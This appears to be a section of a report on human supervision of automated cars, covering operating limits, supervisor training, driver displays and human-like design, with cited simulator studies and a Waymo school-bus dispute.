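A company can stop a system from operating in conditions where people can't supervise it reliably. This works best when software enforces the limit. Waymo can take its whole fleet off freeways in a day, but a warning in an owner's manual depends on someone reading and obeying it. Before the recall, Tesla's customers could use Autopilot on slippery roads against the company's recommendations, and NHTSA found a pattern of cars leaving the road in those conditions.

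Companies may resist limits that cost them business. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while its school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Waymo said its cars were better than human drivers around school buses, while Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. Neither has published a count of encounters that would settle the question, but the refusal is hard to defend because violations had continued after Waymo announced a repair. Koopman suggests penalty points for automated drivers, so that repeated violations would automatically lead to a suspension or a smaller operating area.

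The main weakness of operating limits is that the car has to recognise when it has reached one. A map and a clock are enough to keep a car off a freeway or away from a school at 8 a.m. But a rule against entering construction zones works only as well as the system can recognise them, and that ability may be what is failing.

### Teaching people where the system fails

Training supervisors on known failures would seem to address the opening example. Owners who knew that their car tended to miss debris could stay alert on a road with boxes lying on it, even if the driving looked easy.

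Telling drivers about a system's limits doesn't seem to be enough. Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems (2013) gave people different descriptions of an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and had them drive with it in a simulator three times over six weeks. The drivers tended to forget limits they had read about but never experienced. On the test track, explaining the limits half an hour beforehand didn't prevent the crashes either.

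Practice is more promising. Zhang and colleagues found that people who had already taken over once in an experiment did so faster the next time. A simulator could let a driver or a remote agent experience a rare failure several times in an afternoon, and companies already use recordings of real events to train remote staff. But training can cover only known failures, and a software update can quickly make it outdated. A driver who has learned that the car brakes under bridges may keep watching for this fault long after an update has fixed it and introduced another.

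### Showing what the car has detected

A display could correct a supervisor's picture of the system as it drives, but its effect depends on the content of the message. In a simulator experiment by Jeamin Koo and colleagues (2015), drivers of a car that sometimes braked by itself heard what it was doing ("the car is braking"), why ("obstacle ahead"), or both. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove worst. Those who heard both drove most safely but liked the messages least, and most drivers preferred to hear only the reason.

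Showing drivers how confident the system is can also help. Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) gave some drivers a display of how well the car could cope with conditions such as snow. These drivers took over faster when needed than drivers without the display, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. That could be a good trade if the display is accurate, because it directs their attention to the conditions the car handles poorly. But if the system is confident when it is wrong, drivers may relax when they most need to watch the road.

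A picture of detected objects has a more basic flaw, which is that it doesn't show whether the car will avoid them. Alpamayo-1.5 contained clear information about obstacles that its planned path ran into, so a screen showing everything it had detected would have reassured the driver just before a crash. Showing where the car plans to stop would be more useful. A driver who sees the planned path running through a pedestrian has good reason to brake. Reasoning text is a poor substitute because it may not be what guides the car. Even an accurate picture of the path takes time to read, so it would help more when the car is approaching a queue of traffic than when a child runs into the road.

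### Making the car more like a person

The remaining option is to change the machine so that people's expectations of it become more accurate. Computer vision research has made some progress on this. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) adjusted vision models to match people's judgements of which images are alike. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's, and they performed better on unfamiliar images. Nobody has shown that this would shift a driving system's failures into situations where its supervisor is alert, and such a shift would make oversight worse if the supervisor were fully attentive.

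It is easy to make a car seem human. Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove normally, some used a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and some used the same automated car with a name, Iris, and a woman's voice. People trusted the automated car more when it had the name and voice, and blamed it less for a crash that another driver had caused, although the automation was identical.

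The main danger of human-like design is that a friendly voice or smooth, considerate merging can make supervisors alert in fewer situations without changing where the system fails. Some owners in the 2026 interviews wanted their cars to drive more like local people, and one praised a mode that seemed more human because people roll through stop signs. Driving like local people would make the car's ordinary movements easier to predict, but supervisors could not tell from this whether the car would brake for a box in the road.

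Familiar movement has a clearer benefit for a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, because pedestrians and other drivers have to work out what the car will do without any training. A car that slows early and firmly for a person at the kerb is easier to understand than one that stops for 11 seconds and then sets off, provided that the slowing car does give way.
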